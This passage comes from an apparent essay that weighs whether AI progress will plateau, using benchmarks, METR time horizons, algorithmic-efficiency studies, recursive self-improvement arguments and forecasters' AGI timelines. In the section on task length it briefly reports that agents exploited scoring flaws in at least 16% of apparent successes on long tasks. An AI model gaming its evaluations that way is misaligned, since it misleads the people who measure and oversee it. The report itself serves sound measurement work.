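LeCun has also argued that text cannot teach a model how the physical world works. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table will move if someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency, and GPT-4 later answered it easily. Predicting an outcome in words is still much easier than controlling a robot hand, and 80,000 Hours describes robotics as lagging and perception as a major bottleneck for agents. But Anthropic's Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed at about human level, in 50 hours, using only the images on the screen. LeCun now expects AGI within "several years".

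The lack of continual learning is a more serious objection. A new employee learns from each week's mistakes, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI cannot learn most jobs until models can learn continually and from far fewer examples, which may require a breakthrough.

One possible substitute is to keep a record of the work in the model's context, the text it can read while answering. A contributor to the discussion of Ord's essay calculated that three years of experience at 40,000 tokens a day would come to 44 million tokens. A context of one million tokens, which some models already had in 2025, holds only 25 days of that experience. Models also need training to use very long contexts well. Developers could instead retrain a model regularly on records of its work, but employers would have to share those records.

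The results of 2026 don't settle the matter. Solving an open mathematics problem can take enormous effort, but it doesn't require spending months learning how a particular hospital or laboratory works. 80,000 Hours still listed the inability to keep updating a model's parameters among the biggest weaknesses of current AI in October 2026. It expects researchers to overcome most such obstacles eventually, but thinks these obstacles could delay AGI until the late 2030s. In that case, someone who starts seven years of training now would have several years of practice before AI could learn the job in the same way.

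## Checking whether better algorithms can replace more chips

If compute grows more slowly, AI progress depends more on better training methods. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that methods keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute. That figure is uncertain, and some of the improvement may require more chips. But AI systems have begun to do AI research, which could make methods improve much faster.

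### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency directly by training models with different methods and comparing the compute each needs for the same result. Outsiders can't do this with the leading developers' secret methods, so to make estimates for the whole field, researchers usually collect results from many models, calculate how much of the improvement extra compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the standard threefold estimate.

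Direct experiments give lower figures. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes only 3.7 times. Overall, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, near the bottom of the standard estimate's 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

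The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The podcast's experiment left out reinforcement learning, and some improvements only help models much larger than the ones it trained. Estimates that cover all stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### Cheaper access and better models

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of doctorate-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. The rate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

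These figures measure how quickly an ability gets cheaper once a model has it, not how quickly the best models improve. Costs also fall because chips get cheaper and because developers train small models on the answers of large ones, which requires someone to build the large model first. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are at most about a year behind the leading models. If the best models stopped improving but costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about 46 cents three years later.

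Lower costs can still improve the best abilities available, because the same money buys more thinking time. 80,000 Hours estimates that spending 100,000 times as much gives a user abilities that would otherwise be two years away. At a rate of 13-fold a year, costs fall 100,000-fold in about four and a half years. Cheaper thinking alone might therefore bring two years' worth of progress in that time, a little under half the normal pace. This is optimistic, because the fastest price cuts may apply only to small models that gain less from thinking longer.

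### Why better methods may need more compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023, which the standard estimate puts at 22,000-fold. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with estimates for inventions they did not test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

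The MIT team attributes most of the missing gain to two changes that become more valuable as compute grows. The first is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. In the team's experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. If that trend extended to the large training runs of 2023, an early Transformer would need 352 times less compute than an LSTM. The second is Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data, which gives another 3.7-fold gain. The two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

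An invention like the Transformer can make measured efficiency rise for years without new ideas. The team extrapolates that modern models' advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year when compute grows about fourfold a year, but would grow only about 15% a year if compute grew 1.5-fold. The modern models' advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold as compute grows.

The evidence is limited because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to the biggest training runs magnifies small errors in the measured slopes. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier found that scale had a negligible effect on the size of the gains.

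Finding better methods also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Ideas that work best at large scale may look unremarkable in small tests, so a developer short of chips could overlook them. The Dwarkesh Podcast article adds that much research on model design went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Such work is of little use to a developer whose runs are no longer growing.

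In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a new method helps only if the developer has enough compute to use it. If compute stopped growing, AI would eventually reach a ceiling no matter how many methods researchers invented. But they also give a reason to doubt this case. Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If they expected a long compute shortage, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, as university researchers already do.

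### When AI research speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". In today's version of the idea, AI helps researchers find better training methods, which developers use to train a more capable model on the same chips. The new model helps more with research than the old one did, so the next improvement comes sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and later ones take more work.

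Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this loop would speed up progress without any growth in chips or staff. It has to satisfy the condition

return to research × research gain per unit of ability × ability gain per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The index rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

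The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the product in the condition is about 0.56. In that case, a 10% improvement in efficiency leads to further gains of 5.6%, 3.2%, 1.8% and so on, for a total of about 23% including the first 10%. If the product were 1.2, the further gains would grow each round, from 12% to 14.4% to 17.3% and so on.

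Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true product may be lower than 0.56, but the gain per point appears to be rising. Crossing the threshold would not by itself make progress infinitely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the time for each trip around the loop would also have to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine while training a large model takes months.

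### Evidence from inside the developers

The strongest evidence of faster progress is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

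Most other measures cover only part of the research process. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put the gain in coding at 1.25-fold and, seven months later, at 4-fold. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains. Faster coding has a limited effect on research as a whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the researcher gets only 1.6 times as much done (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4)).

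METR also tested how well AI agents can speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars. Human experts cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that simply paying for more AI research time has sharply diminishing returns.

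Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will overcome such weaknesses. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will exist that "could autonomously build its own successor". In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that month, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that each company could then run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers and might make something like five years of progress in one. He also said that some forecasters with good track records gave about a 10% chance that automated AI research would begin in 2026.

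A METR survey in August 2025 found much lower expectations of a speed-up. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These figures do not directly contradict Clark's, because AI could replace human researchers without tripling that growth rate. The 10 million AI researchers would need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. They might also duplicate each other's work, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the share of duplicated work will grow as developers add agents.

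### Naam's case and the replies

The futurist Ramez Naam makes a detailed sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On his estimate, the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition would be only 0.1 to 0.2, and AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 index points, rather than four times. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a similar gain.

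Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Benchmarks may also exaggerate how well AI handles real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those recorded at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

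METR's assessment of Anthropic, published after Naam's first article, weakens the article's argument that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration. But a doubling of pace at one company doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, especially when the company's computing budget is also growing fast. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses a related objection, that AI would need years of records from each job before it could learn the work. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop progress from accelerating. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 despite the weaknesses in how current models learn.

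The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, questioned in his introduction how much the dispute matters in practice. He expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most areas soon, with or without an explosion. His point is useful for career planning because even Naam, who argues against a sudden explosion, expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies. A self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself can also help make up for a shortage of chips.

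### What each side expects if chip growth slows

Suppose again that compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how progress would change under different assumptions about methods. In the rows where 88% of efficiency gains depend on compute, those gains slow in proportion to compute growth, and AI speeds up only the other 12%.

| Assumption about methods | Efficiency growth per year | Pace of progress | Seven years bring as much as … at the old pace |
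|---|---|---|---|
| Gains do not depend on compute | 3-fold | 61% | 4.2 years |
| 88% of gains depend on compute | 1.5-fold | 33% | 2.3 years |
| Gains do not depend on compute, and AI doubles their speed | 9-fold | 105% | 7.3 years |
| 88% of gains depend on compute, and AI doubles the speed of the rest | 1.7-fold | 38% | 2.7 years |

If better methods do not need more compute, AI only has to double the speed of research to cancel out the slowdown in chips, but the same doubling makes little difference if they mostly depend on it. Nobody has measured the 88% share for current methods, so the second and fourth rows show what a strong dependence on compute would mean and are not forecasts.

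People who expect automated research soon think AI could take over the research before a chip slowdown has much effect. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) projects that compute growth will slow perhaps around 2029, after Clark's date of 2028. On this view, slower chip growth might limit how many AI researchers a company can run, but progress could still be faster than today.

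Naam's argument implies a gradual slowdown, because resources would no longer grow fast enough to maintain the pace. The MIT results suggest that better methods would also become harder to find and less useful just as developers need them most, which would make the slowdown sharper but not turn it into a plateau.

AI could also help end the chip shortage by making chips more profitable to run. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour by doing a skilled employee's work. Such profits would draw trillions of dollars into chip production. But a leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so most of the extra chips would arrive only towards the end of the trainee's seven years, unless AI also sped up construction.

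## Reading the record of capability for signs of a slowdown

If shortages of chips, money or data, or weak training methods, were already holding AI back, its abilities should be rising more slowly than before. As of late 2026, though, the main measures show that AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did earlier. But every measure has faults, and some of these faults can make steady progress look like a plateau or hide a real plateau.

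### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. It saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, and scores then stop rising even if the models keep improving. Suppose ability rises by the same amount every year, and an S-shaped curve links ability to the score. The yearly scores might then be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The annual gain shrinks from a peak of 23 points to 7, although the pace of progress has not changed.

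Tests meant to stay difficult for years can now saturate within months. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI.

Mistakes in a test limit the score a model can reach, which can look like a plateau in progress. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% for nine widely used benchmarks, but the share in a whole test is probably much lower. Its chart labels the figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a program flagged as most suspicious.

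Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or its developer may have tuned it for a particular ranking. In 2025 critics accused Meta of doing both with Llama 4, which Meta disputed. Meta's scores on the Arena, where people vote on which model gives the better answer, then stayed flat until at least March 2026 while other companies' scores rose. Someone who used only Meta's models could have wrongly concluded that AI progress in general had plateaued.

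### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces these problems by merging many benchmarks. A statistical model assigns a difficulty to each test and an ability to each AI model, using the values that best fit all the scores. When an old test saturates, harder ones can still separate the best models. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

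Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Among models without reasoning training, the highest score rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The recent trend predicted a top score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend.

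The top score rises in jumps, with long pauses between them. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model scored 126.5. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model beat that until at least mid-August. By 9 November the record was more than 11 points higher.

Extending Epoch AI's prediction range shows roughly how long it would take to detect a halt or slowdown. If no model beat 174, the top score would drop below the range around August 2027. If the top score kept rising at half the recent pace, it would stay within the range until about the middle of 2028, when the trainee would be a year and a half into the seven years.

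The index covers only abilities that someone has turned into a test, and the practical gain from a 14-point rise may vary greatly from year to year. Scores for the top models are also imprecise. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, a gap equal to almost half a year of progress.

### The length of tasks

METR records how long human experts take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. According to METR (2026), the longest horizon in the group's original data doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, or just over four months, with a 95% range from 104 to 158 days. That faster rate multiplies the horizon by 7.1 a year, compared with 3.3 at the seven-month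 rate.

Some of this acceleration comes from a change in the tasks. When METR revised its test set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

The measure is least reliable for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. According to Metavert, a review found that agents had exploited flaws in the scoring in at least 16% of the apparent successes on such tasks. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the longest horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 40 hours by September. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of more than 16 hours for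 that month, which might suggest a slowdown, but METR has so few long tasks that it can hardly tell 16 hours from 40.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But such an error would affect old and new models alike, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

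METR has also not published time horizons for many of the newest models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

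Growth this fast has to end eventually, and it may follow an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential, slows as it approaches a ceiling and then levels off. Data from the early part of the curve give almost no information about the ceiling.

Let x be the height of the matching exponential as a fraction of the ceiling. A standard S-curve has then reached x ÷ (1 + x) of the ceiling, so

S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 ÷ (1 + x) = 1 − share of the ceiling reached

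An S-curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it first followed, and its growth rate is only 10% lower. That would lengthen a doubling time of 129 days to 143, which is well within METR's range of uncertainty.

The table starts with a time horizon of 12 hours and assumes that without a ceiling it would double every 129 days.

| Ceiling | Now | After one year | After two years |
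|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 12 hours | 49 hours | 87 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 12 hours | 79 hours | 380 hours |
| None | 12 hours | 85 hours | 606 hours |

After two years, progress in the first case has nearly plateaued, while in the third case AI can handle projects that take a person months. After only one year, though, METR's measurements might be too uncertain to tell the three cases apart. The straight line in the Epoch Capabilities Index is similarly ambiguous, because it could be the middle of an S-curve, which is nearly straight.

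The data cannot rule out a ceiling just above today's level, but they give no reason to expect one there. Anyone forecasting a ceiling needs to identify a cause, such as a lack of chips or a weakness in training. New methods can also bring further progress as gains from older ones level off.

### Past announcements of a wall

In late 2024, sceptics seem to have taken Sutskever's remark about levelling gains, which applied only to pretraining, as a verdict on AI progress as a whole. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten points above the best non-reasoning model of that September. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement had nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The exact date is uncertain, and the scores for models from before 2023 are rough, but progress sped up at about the time people were announcing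 a plateau.

The sceptics were partly right about pretraining. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored 137.6 in February 2025. That was 11 points more than GPT-4 and a record for a non-reasoning model, but o1 had scored higher ten weeks earlier. Larger pretraining runs still improved models, but adding reinforcement learning had become a better use of money.

GPT-5 caused a different kind of disappointment in August 2025, because progress that year had been faster than before but slower than some people had hoped. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. That did not happen, and much larger training runs produced no very large jumps. But time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with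 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term.

Other forecasts were too low. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative.

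### Two Stanford verdicts

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026 the panel warned that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. That April, the first finding listed in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) was that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating".

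The two reports disagree less than these statements suggest, because AI100's warning concerns the inputs to AI, while the AI Index's finding concerns the results. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the AI100 panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that limits on data and compute are shifting progress towards reasoning and inference compute. The last is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and that if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models. It therefore expects methods to change, but leaves open whether the pace will last. The computer scientist Toby Walsh sits on both the AI100 panel and the AI Index steering committee.

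Both verdicts have weaknesses. The AI Index supports its claim of acceleration with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where the best models went from 60% of the human level to nearly 100% in a year. One year's gain on one test cannot show that progress is speeding up. The claim also counts wider use of AI, which can grow even if ability does not. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons are better evidence because they compare two periods. AI100's warning fits the future better than the present, because spending on data centres had not fallen behind its trend by late 2026 and the central estimate for the data shortage is around 2029.

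The reports differ more clearly in what they emphasise about the economy. The AI100 panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because it sees no effect in economic statistics or company returns. The AI Index stresses the benefits to American consumers, which it values at $172 billion a year. It also cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. Both reports can be right, since much of the consumer benefit comes from free products. But developers cannot pay for chips with benefits that users get for free, so AI100's point bears more directly on whether progress can continue.

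### New results in mathematics

The mathematics results of 2026 avoid several problems with benchmarks. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think won gold with 35 points. With only seven points left to gain, the competition could not have measured much of the progress that followed.

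In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

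No model could have memorised these answers, because nobody had found them before. The answers can also be checked more reliably than those on most benchmarks. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proofs that a computer could check. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI gained new abilities in 2026.

The proofs are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because proofs can be verified and verifiable tasks suit reinforcement learning especially well. Even in mathematics, most attempts failed. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and made progress on roughly 9% of them.

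### Uneven ability

AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another that seems easier. When Stanford HAI published the AI Index in April 2026, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Leading models beat human chemists on average on one set of chemistry questions, but scored below 20% on a test of replicating astrophysics research.

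Weak areas can improve quickly. On OSWorld, which tests whether agents can do ordinary computer tasks, success rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that success on Terminal-Bench, where agents use a computer's command line, rose from 20% to 77.3% in a year. A low score therefore shows that AI has reached a limit only if the score stays low as new models come out.

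Models still struggle with real office work, which is harder to score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Stanford HAI found that models scored between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. That may be good enough for a first draft, but not for work that nobody checks.

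AI's performance varies even more in physical work. Robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in one software simulation but at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes or washing dishes. Homes are much less predictable than simulations. But driving is physical work too, and by early 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities. In China, Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides in 2025. Both companies operate mostly where the weather is good, and people can take over remotely when a car needs help.

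## Putting probabilities on a plateau and revising them

AI had not plateaued by late 2026, so a forecast depends mostly on whether its inputs can keep growing. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI, argues that they cannot grow at current rates much beyond 2030. He thinks that by then either AI will be able to sustain its own progress or progress will start to slow.

### Why 2030 could be a turning point

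Limits on chips, money and electricity will probably slow the growth of compute after 2028. Todd adds that the supply of researchers is also a limit. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so keeping up the pace of progress takes more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would have around 300,000 by 2033. Todd expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

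80,000 Hours estimates that if compute growth slowed sharply, two years' worth of progress would take three to five years. If workforce growth also slowed sharply, the same progress would take five to seven years. To avoid this slowdown, AI has to earn enough to pay for much larger training runs, or take over much of the research, before the inputs run short. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $10 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Todd expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032.

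This argument affects the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Todd thinks the hazard rate for AGI is highest while compute and staff are growing fastest, and that it drops substantially if AI still cannot contribute to AI research by 2028–2032. People often assume instead that AGI is about equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. If Todd is right, someone who reaches 2033 without seeing AGI should not think of it as overdue.

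### Cases between the two outcomes

Todd admits that the choice between AGI and a slowdown is a simplification. Even the slow outcome would bring a lot of change. If progress keeps its old pace until the end of 2029, then slows so that two years' worth takes five to seven years, the trainee's seven years would still bring as much progress as 4.1 to 4.6 years at the old pace.

AI might also speed up research just enough to make up for weaker inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is still the best evidence on this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does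 not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. If the same share applies to the estimate of 1.4, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If all of this gain comes from better methods and compute growth later falls to 1.5-fold a year, progress will run at about 91% of its old pace. With METR's main estimate of a doubling, it will run at about 130%. Both figures assume that better methods do not need more compute, and would be lower if they do. Still, progress could continue at roughly its old pace for years, without a runaway acceleration or a marked slowdown.

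The speed-up might also compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. A single assessment cannot show whether the speed-up will compound.

### Todd's three scenarios

Todd described three scenarios on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2026, and his article gives each a rough probability.

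Todd gives a 40% chance to the fast scenario, in which developers automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the medium scenario, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. He gives a 30% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives this way before 2036. In the long scenario, the current approach stops producing progress fairly soon, larger training runs become too expensive, and a plateau follows that could last several decades. The remaining 30% covers this scenario and everything else. The figures assume no major pause, and Todd says they can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

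A plateau could even follow a boom. Suppose AI automates all the computer work whose results are easy to check but stays poor at long, ill-defined projects. Revenue would then stop growing, freely available models would catch up with the leaders, and profits would fall. Investors would stop paying for larger training runs, and progress would slow further. Todd counts this scenario as part of the strongest case against impressive progress by 2030. His main reply is that AI already appears to be improving quickly at longer and messier tasks.

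The remaining 30% is not the probability of a plateau, because it includes outcomes such as transformative AI arriving in 2037. In the article's version of the long scenario, AI still gets much better at clearly defined tasks and automates a lot of work, although the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. A doctor or researcher could not treat that scenario as AI staying at its 2026 level.

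### Ord's case for a wide range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should not choose between short and long forecasts. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five.

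Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly all the others are wrong. The second is that individual experts also have wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI to advance very quickly, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

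Todd's figures imply about a 62% chance of transformative AI before the trainee finishes at the end of 2033, and Ord's imply about 30%. Both estimates assume that the hazard rate is constant within each period Todd and Ord describe, and Todd's also assumes that his fast scenario runs to the end of 2029. Todd's hazard rate falls from about 16% a year before 2030 to 11% afterwards. Ord's is about 4% a year for the first five years, 6% or 7% from then until 2038, and about 2% after that.

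A wide range does not justify picking whichever outcome suits you. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Assuming stagnation is the same mistake, even if a plateau is quite possible. Ord's argument is weaker on how much weight each expert deserves, and his figures predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which could justify putting more weight on early dates without narrowing the range much.

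### What individual forecasters expect

Forecasts of "AGI" often concern different events. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) concerns a lower bar, since Legg, another DeepMind founder, uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do.

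Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, in November 2026. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
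|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with broad human-level ability | Within two to three years, as of 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median 2040 |
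| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |

A forecaster can expect full automation to come late without expecting a plateau. Of the two debaters, Erdil forecasts slower progress, but he still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Some forecasters have a stake in the answer. Hassabis and Legg helped found a company that gains investment and staff if people believe AGI is close. Erdil works for the same company, but his forecast is slower than its founders', so his job is unlikely to explain it. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, and campaigns for a slowdown, so his reputation and his cause benefit if people expect AI soon. 80,000 Hours encourages readers to work on AI risks, work that also seems more urgent if AGI is near.

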